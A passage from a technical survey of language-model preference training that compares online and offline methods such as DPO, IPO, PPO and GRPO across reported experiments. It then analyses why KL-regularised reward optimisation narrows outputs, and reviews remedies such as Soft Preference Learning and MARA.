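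The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model directly on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a second T5 model of the same size, the proxy, to predict the gold model's choices. The language model then generated two answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and an IPO update trained the language model on the result. Each run had 4,000 updates of 32 pairs. After training, the gold model compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was hard to beat because it had been trained online against the gold model.

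The experiment covered four datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. On all four, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, in both offline and online training. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its peak was also higher on every dataset, by a large margin for summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two.

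Better tuning is unlikely to explain the online runs' better results. The offline results combine runs with three learning rates, three penalty strengths and up to 20,000 updates, while the online runs all used one setting.

### The same pairs in a different order

An online run trains on answers from thousands of successive versions of the model, so its data may simply cover a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of answers from an online run, about 128,000, along with the proxy's preference labels. They shuffled the pairs and used them as an offline dataset.

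An offline run that uses the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because it starts from the same model and makes the same updates. Tang and colleagues confirmed this, although losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. When the pairs were shuffled, the results were hardly better than those of ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result.

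Wider coverage therefore can't be the main reason for the online advantage on the other three datasets. A plausible reason order matters is that a shuffled dataset often teaches the model about answers it is unlikely to give at that point in training. An early batch may compare two summaries that the model would write only after 3,000 updates, and a late batch may compare two that it stopped writing long ago. In the original order, each pair compares two answers the model is currently likely to give.

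Swamy and colleagues argue that online training works because judging is easier to learn than writing. The shuffled dataset contained the proxy's judgements on 128,000 new pairs, but offline training on it still fell short of online training, so a separate judge was not enough by itself, at least with this loss.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled the pairs to different degrees. A little shuffling left the results unchanged, but shuffling beyond a certain point made them much worse. Slightly outdated answers are therefore nearly as useful as fresh ones, which agrees with later results on semi-online training.

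Another possible explanation is that the answers in the original datasets were poor. The model wrote much better answers by the end of an online run, so Tang and colleagues used this final model to write both answers in every pair. They labelled the pairs with the gold model and trained the starting model on them offline. The starting model improved only slightly. According to the theory behind IPO, it should have done better than the model that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the dataset.

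Two further datasets helped to separate the quality of the answers from their distance to the starting model.

| Source of the two answers in each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | Among the best |
| Starting model, and online model after 800 updates | Among the best |
| Online model after 800 updates, and after 4,000 | Poor |
| Online model after 4,000 updates, for both | Poor |

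The original dataset counts here as close to the starting model's own output because supervised fine-tuning had used both answers from every pair. Offline training worked when at least one answer in each pair resembled what the starting model would write. When neither did, a larger difference between the two answers didn't help. An offline run on data from the starting model begins with the same kind of step as an online run, but the online run can then collect new answers for the next step.

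### Why better classifiers wrote worse answers

Offline training turns the language model into a classifier of answer pairs. If the proxy classifies those pairs more accurately than the language model does, it might give the online run a better training signal.

The proxy matched the gold model's choice on 70% to 90% of its training pairs, while the offline language models peaked at about 70%. It was also more accurate on the new pairs from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the language model drifted from the original data. That fall partly explains why the online runs over-optimised.

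A language model's accuracy in classifying the original preference pairs didn't predict how well it wrote. Among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online models wrote better answers than the offline ones but classified slightly less than half of those pairs correctly.

A language model can classify preference pairs well without writing good answers, because classification is tested on the answers in the pairs and writing is judged on the answers the model generates. After likelihood displacement, in which training makes the preferred answers less likely, a model may rank every pair correctly but seldom write either answer. Its accuracy then doesn't measure the quality of what it writes instead. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the preferred answers became less likely under every method, and their likelihood fell most steeply in offline training.

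Online training has the opposite effect. As soon as the model learns to separate the answers in one batch, it starts to write different answers, which make up the next batch. It never trains on one set of pairs long enough to classify them well, but each update affects answers it is likely to give.

Good classification isn't necessarily harmful. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal language model would also classify every pair correctly. None of the trained models, online or offline, could rank its own answers better than chance, so all of them were probably far from ideal.

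### Imitation and larger models

Offline training's disadvantage could come from contrastive losses, which raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a loss that trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair. Online training kept its advantage on two tasks, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well or slightly better.

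When the model was trained to imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the pairs mattered mainly for the contrastive loss. A model can learn by imitating a good answer even if it would not have written it, whereas a contrastive loss teaches it only which of two answers to favour, which helps little if it would write neither. However, when both answers are bad, imitation still trains the model to produce a bad one.

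When Tang and colleagues increased the language model to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, keeping the proxy the same, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly but did not close. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank much faster on two of the three tasks. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the online advantage would eventually disappear, and the larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer updates.

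These experiments isolate the effect of the answers' source unusually well, but they used T5 models that were far behind the best models of 2024. The prompts came from the training data, so the results don't show how well either approach generalises to new prompts. The gold model's labels are also more consistent than human judgements, which may have made the proxy unusually easy to train. The comparison did not account for the computation each approach requires.

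### How much the algorithm matters beside the data

For general assistants, the choice between PPO and DPO mattered less than the choice of preference data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an assistant based on Llama 2, with both methods on five datasets. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and took PPO's prompts from that dataset too. Four datasets had 60,908 pairs each, and the fifth, Chatbot Arena, had about 20,000. The table gives the average score across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

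| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (AI judgements) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Nectar (AI judgements) | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| StackExchange (votes on posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either method. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets, so a developer with a limited budget would have gained more from better data than from online training.

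The differences were larger on some skills than on average. PPO was better at coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and better at reasoning by 1.3 points. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, even without an example to follow, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. PPO was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset. Users there seem to have favoured more toxic answers, and training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. PPO may simply have learned less of the Chatbot Arena users' preference for toxic answers.

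### When the data is far from the model

The difference can be much larger when the preference data doesn't resemble what the model writes. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that, in theory, every model PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but so do other models that PPO can't reach. Some of these put most of their probability on answers that nobody has judged, as in the three-answer examples in earlier sections.

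They first checked this with a tiny network that chose among eight answers to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting those errors.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human labels for safety and helpfulness. The starting model had already been trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its answers differed from those in the preference data. The dataset's official evaluation models scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

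| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

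Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO made the starting model more like the data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe added another 9 points. Iterative DPO, which used the model's own answers, matched PPO on safety, so most of DPO's original shortfall came from the data rather than the DPO loss.

The difference in helpfulness is harder to explain by the source of the answers. Iterative DPO stayed well below PPO, even though it also trained on fresh answers scored by a reward model. The methods differed in more than the source of their answers, so the remaining gap could come from the loss, the tuning or how often the data was refreshed.

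On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the differences were smaller. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. Refreshing the answers narrowed the gap between DPO and PPO, as one would expect if outdated answers were part of the problem.

### When the judge can't assess new answers

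Online training can benefit from a better reward model, but one that scores higher on tests may add little. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers from the starting model, the larger one increased the average gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points. With PPO, however, the larger reward model raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the benefit was in school maths, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

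Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained against it averaged 61.6, slightly worse than before. RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so this fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicts its reliability in training.

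A weak judge can even reverse the usual result. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset. This weak annotator then labelled the remaining pairs for a larger model to learn from. Their method, confidence-weighted DPO, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

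$$2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the annotator's scores for the answers it prefers and rejects. If the scores differ by 0.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.05. If they differ by 3, it gets a weight of 0.91. The larger model therefore learns mostly from the pairs about which the annotator is confident.

In one comparison on a fixed dataset, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way gave better results than training it with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. But the results were poor when the same kind of annotator judged new answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which an independent reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

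| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Judge | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, confidence-weighted DPO | Weak annotator | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| Online, confidence-weighted DPO | Weak annotator | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Online DPO | Separate reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |

Online training with the weak annotator made the model worse at summarisation than it was before training. The offline scores in this comparison may be wrong, because Afzali and colleagues report identical scores for a different model, OPT-13B. Elsewhere, the researchers give scores of 73.3 and 62.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model. With either set of scores, offline training does better than online training with the weak annotator but worse than online training with the separate reward model. Each result comes from a single run.

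The size of the judge doesn't explain the difference, since the separate reward model also had 0.5 billion parameters. Its training probably prepared it better for the answers it had to judge. The reward model also added preference information that the offline run didn't have, but offline training won when both methods used only the same human labels.

Afzali and colleagues attribute the weak annotator's failure to a mismatch between its training pairs and the language model's own answers. When they plotted numerical representations of the texts, the model's answers were in a different region from both the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. The annotator's accuracy was also low to begin with. Its choices matched human preferences on only 63% of unseen pairs from the Anthropic data, where guessing would give 50%.

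Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training with a judge trained on the same pairs as the offline model, but their setup gave the judge several advantages. At first it was as large as the language model, it was trained on all the pairs instead of 30%, and its labels came from a single consistent source. The starting model had also been trained to imitate both answers in every pair, so its first answers were close to the judge's training data. Guo and colleagues' earlier results fit the same pattern, since online DPO did worse than offline DPO on summarisation when the annotator was no larger than the model being trained.

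### When small mistakes ruin an answer

One wrong line can make a program fail completely, whereas a slightly worse chatbot answer can still be useful. Xu and colleagues tested code generation on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases that check whether a program works. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. If none was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of introductory problems solved by at least one of five programs.

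| Code Llama model | After supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion parameters | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion parameters | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO made all three models worse, while PPO helped the two larger ones. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the 34-billion-parameter model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit 10. It solved 15.2% of the problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and began to write meaningless code.

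The test cases label programs with almost no errors, so bad labels can't explain DPO's failure. But PPO tested new programs throughout training, which gave it information missing from the fixed pairs. The results therefore show the value of repeated testing as well as fresh answers.

PPO's success also depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues ran it. With batches of 64, PPO lowered the largest model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised the score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. A comparison that used the first version of PPO would therefore have favoured DPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' 2025 experiments on mathematics, online DPO did as well as GRPO, which also suggests that DPO's loss does not always explain its weaker results on tasks with strict right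 answers.

A similar contrast appears in a task unrelated to code. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. The model has to answer with two numbers in brackets, each between −6 and 6, and any other format is useless. The researchers used about 90,000 listener responses to build a map that estimates how well people like every possible setting for a given request, and they used this map in place of a trained reward model.

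GRPO used the map to score new answers and gave malformed ones the lowest reward, −1. For DPO, the starting model wrote answers in advance. The researchers labelled answers with high-scoring settings as preferred, and low-scoring or malformed answers as rejected. If the model had missed the best settings on the map, they added those settings to the preferred answers. The table gives the percentage of answers to held-out requests that were correctly formatted, at different KL penalty strengths.

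| $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO, 1.5 billion parameters | DPO, 0.5 billion parameters | DPO, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

GRPO kept the format even without a penalty for drift, because every new kind of malformed answer got a low score as soon as it appeared. The DPO pairs also contained malformed answers, but only the kinds that the starting model had produced.

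When $\beta$ is zero, the DPO loss as Stylianou and colleagues write it is the same for every model, so training should change nothing, and the 0% in the first row may describe the untrained model. The runs at $\beta = 0.1$ are better evidence that weak regularisation is dangerous, but a stronger penalty doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the larger model also did badly at 1.0. The stronger penalty may have kept that model close to a starting point that doesn't follow the format well.

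Training with GRPO and then DPO gave the best single result. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 60% of the best possible listener score this way, against 53% with GRPO alone. But adding the DPO stage lowered the score in three of the five configurations tested at that size.

DPO's low listener scores are mostly due to malformed answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the smaller DPO model averaged 31% of the best possible score, with malformed answers counted as zero. If 47% of its answers were valid, the valid ones averaged about 66%, which is higher than the 49% for GRPO at the same setting. Stylianou and colleagues deliberately left out constrained decoding, which restricts a model to tokens that fit a required format. It would have prevented the format failures without online training.

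## Why optimising a reward narrows a model's outputs

Most of the controlled comparisons score answers one at a time, so a model that gave the same good answer to a prompt every time would do well in them. Preference training pushes models towards this kind of repetition. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, and with the usual settings it covers only a narrow range of answers, even when people's preferences are mild. The training process, whether online or offline, can narrow the outputs further.

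### From a 60% majority to 98% of outputs

The exact solution to the shared objective multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, which cancels in the ratio of two answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap $r_1 - r_2$ is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives

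$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of people prefer the first answer, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the ideal model gives the first one 98% of the time.

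In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive an equivalent formula and report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal model gives the first answer when the reference model has no preference.

| People who prefer the first answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
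| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the population's split. Smaller values exaggerate it, though an exact tie stays a tie.

The same narrowing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral reference model, the formula gives a higher minimum wage as the answer in 99.996% of outputs.

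For DPO, the formula holds only if the data records how people split, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't do.

Whether this exaggeration is a fault depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues accept that it can help when the minority's choices are mistakes, because it then works like a majority vote. Raters disagree about 37% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. But minority opinions about inequality and unusual stories aren't mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already called the extreme form of this exaggeration "preference collapse" and attributed it to the KL penalty.

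### Reward scale and penalty strength

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) apply the first of these ratios to rewards of any kind, including automatic checks. They conclude that the usual reward scales and penalty strengths produce a narrow target, so a model can lose diversity even when training works perfectly.

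When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, only their rewards determine which is more likely after optimisation. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential term is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the ideal model as in the reference model. This is the normal case with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, but it is a weaker one because the imbalance was already in the reference model.

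When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely. In one of their examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and an unfamiliar one has 1, but the reference model gives the familiar answer about 6.7 times as often as the unfamiliar one. The formula divides the probability between them as follows.

| $\beta$ | Familiar answer, reward 0.75 | Unfamiliar answer, reward 1 |
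|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Both answers stay common only within a limited range of $\beta$. A real prompt has many good answers with different rewards and reference probabilities, so a single value of $\beta$ is unlikely to keep them all common.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. This is true, but it allows probabilities such as $10^{-43}$, which are effectively zero.

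### What survives of the "mode-seeking" account

The common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence used as the penalty. The standard penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers. On this account, reverse KL is "mode-seeking", because it leads the trained model to concentrate on one cluster of likely answers (a mode), while forward KL is "mass-covering", because it leads the model to spread over all of them.

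The usual illustration is a single bell curve fitted to a target with two equal peaks, as in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025). Minimising forward KL puts the curve between the peaks, while minimising reverse KL puts it on one of them. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact result for a target made of separate components. If the fitted distribution must be one of these components, its reverse KL divergence from the target is minus the logarithm of that component's weight. With weights of 60% and 40%, the divergences are 0.51 and 0.92, so minimising reverse KL selects the larger component, with no separate penalty for missing the other.

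These results depend on the fitted distribution being too simple to match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model can reduce either divergence to zero, and it then reproduces every peak. They also show that training on the standard objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the model to the ideal distribution. So if a flexible model has only one peak after perfect training, the ideal distribution also has only one.

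Changing the penalty to forward KL doesn't guarantee variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's ratio. The next table applies both formulas to two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and shows the probability of the better one.

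| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95% |
| 0.001 | about 100% | 99.5% |

Both targets narrow as $\beta$ shrinks, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' main point. The direction of the penalty still affects the less likely answers. At $\beta = 0.001$, the second answer makes up one output in 200 under the forward penalty and effectively none under the reverse penalty.

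The common account is better supported for supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the forward KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this objective strongly penalises a model for dropping a kind of answer that the demonstrations contain. The penalty doesn't protect other kinds of answer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that fitting data from only some modes drives the probability of the others to zero.

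More variety doesn't always improve results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and got better results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

### How online training overshoots its target

The optimum is where training would end if it ran perfectly and for long enough, but some runs have more than one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Ai2 trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers, so how much variety remains depends on the path training takes.

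Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. When training simply maximises the average reward, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of any two outcomes change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, its reward minus the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, because the model learns from an outcome only as often as it samples it. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gets the bigger boost, becomes more common still, and then gets an even bigger boost.

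Suppose a model starts by giving one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Solving the equations gives the following path for the probabilities.

| Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 5.5% | 69% | 26% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |
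| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

The optimum with a KL penalty would keep the original 3-to-2 ratio, so the correct answers would approach 60% and 40%. Here the first correct answer ends up about 13 times as common as the second, though both earn the same reward.

This calculation uses exact averages, but a real run uses small samples, so chance also affects the result. A correct answer with a 5% probability is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight samples. If such a group contains other correct answers along with some wrong ones, the update makes those correct answers more likely, partly by taking probability from the missing one. An answer missing from several early groups therefore becomes less likely to appear in later ones, and once the model stops sampling it, the model gets no feedback on it.

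Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the feedback loop on a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus meant to preserve variety.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the path training takes matters with language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In their theory, the ideal model keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, yet all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which the starting model produced more often, but some collapsed to 2, so the starting ratio can't be the whole explanation.

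A KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps every correct answer. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties. A weak penalty may still not be enough in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues saw runs collapse with penalties in the usual range, from 0.001 to 0.03.

*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in image generators, where kinds of image that the model no longer samples stop contributing to its updates. The images became more alike, but the model's entropy at each step stayed constant because a preset noise schedule fixes it. Language models have no such schedule, but the result suggests that entropy can be an unreliable measure of visible variety.

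### How offline training removes acceptable answers

Offline training has no sampling loop, so it narrows outputs in a different way. The rejected answer in a preference pair is often good. If 40% of people would have chosen it, a model that answered in proportion to people's preferences would give it 40% of the time. But a dataset with one label per pair usually marks it as worse, and DPO keeps lowering its probability.

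Karouzos and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes DPO's suppression of rejected answers to an imbalance in its gradient. The loss depends on the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities, so it is more sensitive to whichever probability is smaller. If the preferred answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 1%, lowering the rejected answer's probability by 0.01 percentage points reduces the loss ten times as much as raising the preferred answer's by the same amount.

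The probability removed has to go somewhere, and likelihood displacement can send it to answers nobody has judged. Even without displacement, it tends to go to whatever was already common. Suppose the two answers in a pair have diverged, and the model is choosing the next token of the rejected one. That token has a probability of 40%, and two alternatives have 50% and 10%. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability raises the score of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. If the model could adjust the scores directly, a step of size 1 would change the probabilities like this:

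| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40% | 19% |
| Common alternative | 50% | 71% |
| Rare alternative | 10% | 9.6% |

The common alternative gains everything the rejected token loses, and the rare one loses a little as well. No annotator compared the two alternatives.

### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

Slocum and colleagues change the target. The KL penalty combines two terms: the entropy $H(\pi)$, which measures variety, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The standard objective applies the same weight $\beta$ to both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$:

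$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio between two answers becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a neutral reference model, a 60% preference gives 60% of outputs. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ restores the standard method. An offline version needs only a small change to the DPO loss:

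$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The formula also shows the drawback of a large $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent on the reference ratio is only 0.1. Suppose a garbled answer is $e^{50}$ times less likely than a sensible one under the reference model. If the two have equal rewards, the garbled answer is only $e^{5}$, or about 150, times less likely after optimisation. There are far more garbled answers than sensible ones, so they could make up a noticeable share of the output. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked best.

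They trained Mistral 7B models and compared SPL with a common alternative, sampling from a DPO model at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model produced two examples that both featured a Dr Amelia and her ailing father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of nonsense. SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than a higher temperature did on all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures.

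On the hardest problems in the GSM8K maths set, with 128 attempts each, SPL's success rate was 10% higher than standard DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO at a raised temperature. Standard DPO was better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works. These tests used the offline loss, so they don't show how well separate weights work in online RL.

### Adjusting the reward for good answers

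GX-Chen and colleagues also change the target, but through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes all the sampled answers that score above a threshold and picks as an anchor $z$ the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every answer $y$ above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

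The second term gives unlikely answers a bonus just large enough to cancel the reference model's bias towards likely ones. At the optimum, all answers above the threshold are equally likely.

In many runs on the task of outputting 1 or 2, MARA produced both numbers almost equally often. In open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, a separate reward model rated MARA's answers above GRPO's. MARA averaged 4.14 functionally distinct answers with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the gains with the reverse penalty could easily be noise, but those with the forward penalty were more than twice the standard error. With either penalty, MARA's answers varied less in meaning than the untrained model's, by one measure.

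MARA could also make over-optimisation worse when the reward comes from a reward model. The KL penalty normally limits the probability of strange answers that the reward model overrates. With MARA, a strange answer that scores above the threshold becomes as likely as a good ordinary one.

### Giving rare outcomes more credit

Sinha and colleagues change the update instead. Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which cancels the factor that causes the feedback loop. In their version of GRPO, the reward for outcome $o$ becomes

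$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \epsilon)}$$

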